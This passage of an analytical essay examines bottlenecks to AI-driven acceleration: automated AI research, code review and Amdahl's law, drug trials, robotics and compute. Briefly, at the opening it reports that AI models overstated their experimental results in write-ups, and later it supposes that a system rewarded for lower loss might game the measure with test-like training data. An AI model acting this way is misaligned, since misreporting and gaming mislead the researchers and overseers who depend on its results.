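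This is a serious difficulty for Patel's argument, because the task seems to have the measurable goal and the means to run experiments that the argument calls for. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. An automated research department that relied on such overstated results would base its next experiments on ideas that don't work. On the other hand, thousands of dollars is very little next to an AI company's research budget, and one training method is a small sample. The newer models' results are weaker evidence about invention, since those models had seen the answer.

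Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. As with the political-science plans, the agents could do the technical work but didn't produce good research.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings. An AI that writes code and runs experiments quickly can greatly speed up a good researcher, as long as the researcher chooses the experiments and notices when a result is wrong. Full automation requires AI to do that work too. Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, so most of the evidence for acceleration comes from a period when people still led most of the work.

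### OpenAI's record of prediction loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

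Scaling laws, the usual formulas for how loss falls as developers add computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. A sevenfold acceleration probably means that something else also improved, such as the methods or the data. The measure also stays informative when models get nearly everything right, unlike a benchmark that counts solved tasks.

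However, the record doesn't identify who made the discoveries. OpenAI says AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, which suggests the company doesn't think this has happened in pretraining yet. Lower loss also doesn't translate into greater ability at a fixed rate. A model may predict code much better but be only slightly more useful to programmers.

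OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limits based on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its pretraining loss.

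This weakens Patel's reply to Wu, in which loss was the main example of a reliable measure. Researchers who want a better model have little reason to game their own measure, but a system rewarded for lowering loss might well do so, for instance by filling the training data with text that resembles the test set. Human researchers would then have to detect this.

Kaplan's other figures suggest that software can advance a long way without larger training runs. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can keep its final training runs fairly small and still need enormous computing power for the experiments that make them efficient.

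### Whether research can accelerate on the same chips

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about software-only acceleration. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, described it as a loop that continues through many orders of magnitude before it runs out, while computing power stays fixed and outside data stays roughly fixed. Such a loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil considers the evidence too weak to justify much confidence that this will happen, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

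Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the forecasting project AI 2027, thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. In this forecast, faster research would then fairly quickly remove weaknesses such as AI's need for so many examples, and AI would learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

Greenblatt's formula helps to locate the disagreement. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips supply twice as much AI research labour, then with compute fixed, total research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next doubling will take less time than the last if it needs less than 1.46 times as much effort, and more time if it needs more. If each doubling needs 1.3 times as much effort as the one before, then after ten doublings the next takes less than a third as long as the first.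 If each needs 1.6 times as much, it takes nearly two and a half times as long.

Nobody has measured this number well enough to tell 1.3 from 1.6. According to Epoch AI, estimates of software progress depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and relaxing some of those assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. If much of the past progress came from methods that work only in larger training runs, past rates of progress would also overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

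Evidence of rapid progress without more computing power should change Erdil's estimate. Anthropic's acceleration is ambiguous evidence, because its research compute may have grown along with its use of AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. If those reports showed research compute growing no faster than before while progress stayed at twice its old pace, Tadepalli's explanation would fail and Erdil's probability should rise. It would also be strong evidence if an AI passed a test like Epoch AI's by inventing a training method that people then confirmed at full scale.

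Kokotajlo's forecast depends first on full automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If the share of research that Claude leads levelled off well short of full automation, Kokotajlo should expect a longer wait. It would count more heavily against the forecast if AI took over nearly all of the research but progress stayed at about twice its old pace. Experiments would then be the remaining limit, and more AI researchers wouldn't remove it.

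## Human review and the other steps around an automated task

Experiments often delay AI research, but in an ordinary software company, AI-written code more often has to wait for people. Suppose a theatre wants its ticket website to offer refunds. A manager first has to decide that refunds are better than, say, exchanges. Someone then specifies the rules, such as how late a customer can cancel and who pays the card fee. An engineer writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the product. The team then tests refunds with a real payment system and releases the feature, which benefits customers only once they find and use it.

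### What faster coding does to delivery time

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up one step in a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the step takes, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose the refunds take 20 working days to deliver: four for deciding, three for specifying, six for coding, three for review, two for testing and two for release. Coding is 30% of the total. If it becomes ten times as fast, it takes 0.6 days instead of six and the whole job takes 14.6 days, so delivery is 1.37 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave 14 days of other work, which limits the speed-up to 1.43 times.

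Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development, which would limit the overall speedup from automating it to between 1.33 and 1.54 times. The share must be much higher for a lone programmer with no manager or reviewer.

Amdahl's law assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but reviewers who receive more code may fall behind. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where changes arrive at random, the average time from submission to approval is 1/(capacity − arrivals). If reviewers can handle ten changes a day and receive eight, a change takes half a day on average. If they receive nine and a half, it takes two days. Above ten, the backlog keeps growing. But engineers who spend less time coding can help with review, which the law also ignores.

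### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

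Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and some of that may also have come from AI, for example through better models. Two stricter methods give an average effect of only 14% to 18% from starting to use AI, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

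The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was about 44% in projects created since 2022, but in older ones it was 12%, which is not clearly different from zero.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed a lot in response:

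| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the surge. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review, which didn't get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

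Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, because someone has to notice a problem and choose to revert the change. Code that works today but is hard to alter next year wouldn't show up in the share of reverts.

Human reviewers can catch such problems. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have refused to merge about half of those that passed the automatic tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to fix the original problem. That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged. The AI models dated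 from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so current models working with a reviewer would probably do better.

### From lines of code to software people use

The gain from AI coding tools shrinks at each step from code to finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active people a year earlier. They separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

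Commits (saved sets of related changes) rose by 40% when developers used autocomplete, by 140% when they also used supervised agents, and by 180% with all three. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (numbered versions that users can install) rose by 30%.

People may adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To test for this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by about 23%, far less than the 109% they found for supervised agents alone.

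They explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25, so extra code is a very poor replacement for the work of reviewing and assembling it. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

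(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling one stage therefore raises the next by about 43%. An unlimited increase raises it by only 59%, because the first term vanishes and the second remains. Applying the formula repeatedly shows what would happen if code became unlimited and nothing else changed:

| Stage | Unlimited code, by the formula | Measured, autocomplete | Measured, supervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
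| Lines of code | Unlimited | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +59% | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +32% | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +20% | +11% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +20% |

At every later stage, supervised agents exceed what unlimited code alone could achieve. This suggests that they also help with some of the later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer, and that the bottleneck moves as the tools improve. The formula's exact values are less reliable because they come from fitting five numbers. AI tends to write longer code than people, which inflates the first row. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to.

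Finding users is another step. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps, measured by ratings over their first three months, has not risen. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to try new apps than before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell which. If the limit is people's time, better AI reviewers and testers wouldn't help much. Their data also omit software that companies build for their own staff, which may have users waiting for it.

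### Trials that timed developers

In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They used AI tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

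That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both results are consistent with no effect, but the trial probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report*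 (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

Self-reports give much larger numbers. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times. The medians for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that were previously not worth the effort. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks but that the project hardly needs. Even the figures for value may be too high, since participants in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

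### Chains of automated steps

If a person has to check every AI result before the next step can start, automating one step may save very little. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI does several adjacent steps and a person checks only the last. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, so the data scientist reads only the draft report and not the intermediate results.

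Suppose each of those three steps takes a person 30 minutes, and checking any AI result also takes 30 minutes. If the check fails, AI starts again, and its own running time is negligible. The person's average time is then:

| Chance AI gets each step right | Person does all three | AI does one, person checks it and does two | AI does all three, person checks the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 minutes | 110 | 139 |
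| 70% | 90 minutes | 103 | 87 |
| 80% | 90 minutes | 98 | 59 |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 93 | 41 |

Checking a step takes as long as doing it, so handing any single step to the AI saves no time. Handing over all three steps at once, however, saves more than half the time at 90% reliability. This becomes worthwhile only just above 69%, so an improvement from 50% to 69% brings no gain, but each further improvement saves a lot of time. A firm could therefore see almost no benefit from several generations of AI and then reorganise the work within a year.

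The order of the steps matters too. If a person has to do the middle step, AI can't chain the first and third, and automating them saves no time in this example. If the two steps AI can do are next to each other, a chain at 90% reliability takes 37 minutes instead of 60. The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how much time a firm will save.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues find patterns like this in data on how people use AI. Steps done by AI tend to be next to each other, and the same kind of step is more likely to be done by AI when the steps next to it are too. Among workflows with equal shares of steps suited to AI, AI does less of the work when those steps are scattered. These data show where people use AI but not how much time it saves them.

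The model also assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no more effort than checking one step. I expect this assumption to fail most often, because longer chains save more checks but also hide more of the possible mistakes. In GPT-6 Astra's flawed pilot experiment for Epoch AI, for example, a key finding came from a badly chosen setting, and anyone reading only the final report would have had to suspect this to catch it.

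### Whether AI can do the review too

AI could take over the other steps as well. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer advises looking for the steps where people spend too much time and seeing whether AI can help there. In the theatre example, if coding, review, testing and release all became instant, only the seven days of deciding and specifying would remain, and delivery would be 2.9 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would also require cutting those seven days to two.

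AI already does a lot of reviewing, as the company with the doubled pull requests shows. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers' review habits, reports that while 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, at most 23% let it write review comments on its own. The study doesn't support the claim that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review. But its evidence is a correlation, and teams with too many pull requests may be the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

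AI can replace some parts of human review more fully than others. One part is checking correctness, such as whether the theatre's code ever refunds the same ticket twice. The limit here is technical, and better tests, formal proofs and more reliable AI reviewers can reduce the human work, although a reviewer that shares the author's blind spots will miss the same mistakes. Somebody also has to state the refund rules correctly, as with theorems in Lean.

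Another part of review is taking responsibility. If the code pays customers twice, the theatre wants someone who has agreed to answer for it. Requiring a person's approval is a choice, except where the law demands it, and a better verifier doesn't remove the requirement. It can be sensible, because a person who may lose a job or a customer has a reason to be careful. But approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the code, as the many approvals without comment suggest.

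Firms are already making this choice differently. The company that He and colleagues studied began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI authorship, a rate that hardly changed after coding agents arrived. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%, so part of the gap between the two rates predates agents.

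A firm can also keep someone responsible without asking that person to approve every change. The theatre could put one engineer in charge of refunds, with a daily limit on how much the system can pay out and an alarm if refunds suddenly rise. The engineer's work then wouldn't grow with the number of pull requests. This arrangement would suit changes that are easy to undo, such as the wording of a help page, much better than changes to how the site stores card details.

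Reading less code also leaves fewer people who know how the software works, because engineers learn a system partly by reviewing each other's changes. This may cause no problems for months. But if refunds fail on the night a show is cancelled, the engineer in charge has to decide whether to trust an AI's repair to code that nobody at the theatre has read.

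## Experiments, clinical trials and physical work

Some results can't be checked until somebody makes something and waits. If a model designs a small protein to stick to a target in the body, a laboratory has to order DNA that encodes the design, get cells to produce the protein, purify it and test whether it sticks to the target. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gives this dependence on laboratories as the reason AI's gains have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics.

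Experiments are slow partly because setting them up takes time, each test costs money, and noisy measurements have to be repeated. A bigger budget helps with all of these by paying for more staff, equipment and repeats. But it doesn't make cells grow faster, and observing a drug's effects over a year still takes a year.

### Proteins designed in a day and tested for weeks

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed proteins to bind 15 targets. Claude ran specialised protein models by itself in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, while a specialist needs weeks or months per target for the same work. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The share that bound was 22% to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Laboratory testing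 still takes weeks and now accounts for most of the delay.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported a version of this in which the general-purpose model designed the proteins' shapes itself, using reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11%) bound their targets. Results varied widely between targets, and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one and a single success for another.

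If every design had the same chance of binding, a laboratory that wanted a 90% chance of at least one success would need to test about 20 designs at OpenAI's rate and about six at Claude's best rate. Testing fewer designs saves money but hardly any time, because the laboratory can test all 20 at once.

A computer score would remove the wait for laboratory results, but developers don't yet trust one enough to replace them. OpenAI wrote in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal model scored 43.7% on one computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. In the laboratory, GPT-6.2's success rate was 11%, below the 19% in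 RFdiffusion's original paper. The two comparisons involve different OpenAI models and tasks, so they don't prove the benchmark wrong, but only the laboratory comparison involved real proteins.

### If discovery took no time

Binding is an early step towards a medicine. Researchers still have to find out whether the protein binds anything else, survives in the body, has the intended effect and is safe. Answering the last two questions eventually requires testing in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose, often in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II trials are usually the first real test of whether the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

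The table combines two standard sources. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Steven Paul and colleagues, 2010) provides the cost estimates, as well as the estimated times and success rates for the stages before human trials. The remaining figures come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's *Clinical Development Success Rates* (2021), which covers trials between 2011 and 2020. The costs are in 2008 dollars and would be higher today.

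| Stage | Average time | Cost per candidate | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | $13.5 million | 51% |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | $15 million | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | $40 million | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | $150 million | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | $40 million | 91% |

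The whole process of developing a drug takes 16 years. If AI found the perfect molecule instantly and nothing else changed, development would take 11.5 years, which is 28% less. If AI also made the safety tests before human trials unnecessary, it would take 10.5 years. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the time spent on both steps would make the process only about one and a half times as fast.

AI could do more good by choosing better drugs to test. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, so the cost of each approved drug includes the cost of many failures. On these figures, trials and review cost about $785 million per approved drug. If the Phase II success rate rose from 29% to 50%, that cost would fall to about $590 million, and the same number of Phase I trials would produce 1.7 times as many medicines, though each would still take just as long to get through trials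 and review.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

One of the strongest results so far is for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a Phase II trial that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

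Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further, with its owner, Takeda, announcing in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Chemists found the molecule with software from the company Schrödinger, which combines physical simulation with machine learning. Whether the drug counts as AI-designed depends on how much of the work software must do to earn that label.

Promising early trial results can also fail to hold up. Recursion used machine learning to pick out an existing compound, REC-994, to treat a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Scans after a year showed signs of a possible benefit, but longer follow-up didn't confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. More analysis after the first year could not have supplied the longer-term data.

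Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, about 40% succeeded, but that figure is based on only ten drugs, too few to distinguish it from the usual 29%. AI may therefore be better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at predicting which ones will cure a disease. That would make sense, since far more data exist on how molecules behave than on what causes most diseases.

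### The returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI model working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and predicted that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His main reason is that a few discoveries, such as gene editing and cheap genome sequencing, have driven much of the progress in biology so far. Talented people made these discoveries, often years after they had become possible, so more talent should produce more of them sooner. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast, because it sells AI to drug companies and, according to R&D World, plans its own search for drugs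 against neglected diseases.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, answers Amodei's question with a model. It has three determinants: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. If r(j) is the output of task j, the rate of progress is proportional to

(∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

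This is a kind of average over all tasks. The parameter θ measures the strength of bottlenecks, and the more negative it is, the more the weakest tasks determine the result. The corresponding elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − θ). Jones uses θ = −1, or σ = 0.5, because an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields found about that value in the median field. That study was about how researchers of different ability combine in teams, so its estimate may not apply exactly to AI.

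About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, and people kept their present tasks, progress would be 1/(⅔)², or 2.25, times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machines' share, and microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators stayed as they were, progress would be just 1.44 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks from people:

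| Share of researchers' present tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up, with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks, however clever the machines are. Jones replies to Amodei that a "country of geniuses" won't produce this acceleration if more than half of those tasks can't be done on a computer. Jones also points out that researchers have already had something like infinite improvement on some tasks. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up nearly that much.

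Both sides can accept this arithmetic, since Amodei also expected experiments and human institutions to become the limits. The two sides disagree about how many experiments AI would need and how long each would have to take.

### How much of science needs hands

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which Jones co-led, puts numbers into a model of this kind. It divides research into 7,262 tasks and combines records of how scientists use Claude with a survey of 528 researchers. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) gives the estimated output relative to research without AI:

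| Field | Today's AI, used by everyone | All non-physical tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Hands-on work takes 38% to 41% of researchers' hours in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, and about 4% in most other fields. The limit of 16 comes from assuming that AI costs about $6 for work that costs $95 when a researcher does it. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, stresses that these are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts.

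The figure for chemistry comes from Jones's formula. If 40% of the work stays at its old cost, the cost of the rest falls to a sixteenth and σ is 0.5, output per dollar rises by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.6 × √(1/16))², or about 3.3. Halving the price of AI again would nearly double output per dollar in computer science, but in chemistry would raise it only to about 3.9 times its original level. Even if AI were free, output per dollar in chemistry would reach only 6.25 times its original level.

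The model measures progress per dollar, not per year. A laboratory that spends less on analysis can hire more people to run experiments in parallel, which counts as a gain in the model. But the extra money can't shorten a year of follow-up, so the model may overstate how quickly medicine will progress.

The study also scored how well AI can do each task. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with how well the task suits reinforcement learning and −0.57 with how much physical work it involves. This fits the argument that automatic checks determine where AI advances. However, a language model produced the ability scores, so they are weaker evidence than measured performance.

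In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. A laboratory can choose the best ideas from a longer list, but somebody still has to test them. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, so much of the help is with work other than running experiments.

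### How the limits could loosen

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 × (s/d)²

patients in each group, where d is the average difference the drug makes and s is how much patients vary. If the drug shifts the average by a fifth of that variation, each group needs 400 patients. If the effect is four times as large, 25 are enough. A company can recruit 50 patients much faster than 800, so better drugs would mean faster trials.

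However, a large benefit doesn't make rare harms easier to find. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators cleared in about nine months, as an example of speed. Governments paid for them in advance, companies overlapped the stages, and the virus was so common that enough infections occurred within months to test the vaccines. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds would take many years to show a difference, unless researchers found an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted the disease. AI might help find such a sign, but confirming that the sign predicts dementia would take years of data.

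Automated laboratories can shorten the parts of experiments that depend on people. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. The work cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Each round tested about 6,000 mixtures, so the project needed only six cycles of designing, waiting and learning. If AI can learn enough from each large batch to need fewer rounds, slow experiments will delay research much less.

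Some of the delay in laboratories comes from waiting rather than physical work. In a second test in Anthropic's August article, Claude analysed data from two instruments that identify a chemical and measure its purity. The instruments take minutes per sample, and Claude processed the results in 23 minutes. The contract laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, because samples wait their turn. Likewise, each patient in the rentosertib trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, but the trial lasted more than a year. Better software could help to find suitable patients and prepare paperwork, although the rules for approving medicines also set a minimum time.

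Simulation would help most if it could replace experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, came close to doing this for one laboratory task. Jones observes that it hasn't greatly accelerated drug design as a whole, because shape is only one of many things a drug developer has to know. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite evidence that AlphaFold directed more basic research towards proteins whose shapes had been unknown. They also cite studies in which AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and in companies with enough expertise to reject its false leads. A simulator of the whole body would need data on the effects of many drugs in many people, and most of those data come from trials.

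The number of rounds of development matters more than any single delay. Amodei thinks a drug could take about a year from start to finish, which would allow several attempts within a decade, each informed by the last. At 11.5 years per drug, even the first attempt wouldn't be finished within the decade. Unless trials get much shorter, Amodei's forecast would have to rely on drugs already in development and on getting new ones right the first time.

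### Robots

Robots could eventually take over most of the hands-on work in laboratories, as well as work in factories, warehouses and homes. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift would fail about 20 times. Those failures may be tolerable if the robot detects them and tries again, but not if somebody has to stop the line.

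A production line is also an easy place for a robot to work. The parts come from a known set, arrive in roughly the same place and go to a known destination. An electrician who rewires old houses has to deal with a different layout in each one, often without knowing what is behind the walls.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had several of them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model used mainly for text and code, but it failed more than a third of the time even though the simulation had no worn joints, slippery floors or people walking past.

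Simulation is useful for training robots as well as testing them. One real robot that needs 30 seconds per attempt can make 2,880 attempts a day, if it never breaks and somebody puts the objects back after each attempt. A thousand simulated robots running at 100 times normal speed could make 288 million a day, all from identical starting points. A program can also check immediately whether a part is in its box. For tasks like these, the main difficulty is making the simulation realistic enough, especially for soft or slippery things such as cables, cloth and food.

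Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a reason to expect physical work to be automated long after mental work. The paradox is that movements people find effortless can require far more computation than reasoning they find hard. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of mental work, and computing power grows by 22% a year. Machines then take over physical work about 80 years after mental work. But both numbers are rough assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the same gap would close in about 23 years, and better methods could shrink the gap itself. The Mercedes-Benz result suggests that the gap is already fairly small for some physical tasks.

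Factories will probably adopt robots first because they can arrange the work to suit the machines, though companies would still have to build the robots in large numbers. In a home or hospital, a robot has to adapt to its surroundings, and mistakes such as dropping a patient are harder to undo.

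## Chips, electricity and construction

A company that has trained an AI model can copy it in minutes, but each copy needs chips, memory and electricity to run. The supply of these limits how many tasks AI can do at once and affects what each task costs.

### What a running copy costs

Suppose running one copy of an AI model continuously takes a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. The true figure varies enormously between models, and several copies often share a chip. The world's data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025, enough to run 55 million such copies if they did nothing else. That would be a huge workforce for one company, but it is small compared with the world's more than three billion workers.

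Memory also limits how many copies of a model a machine can run at once. The copies can share one set of weights, but each has to store its own intermediate results for everything it has read during its task. A machine with 2,000 gigabytes of fast memory, half of it filled by the weights, can run 50 copies if each needs 20 gigabytes of its own. If the tasks get twice as long and each copy needs 40 gigabytes, the machine can run only 25.

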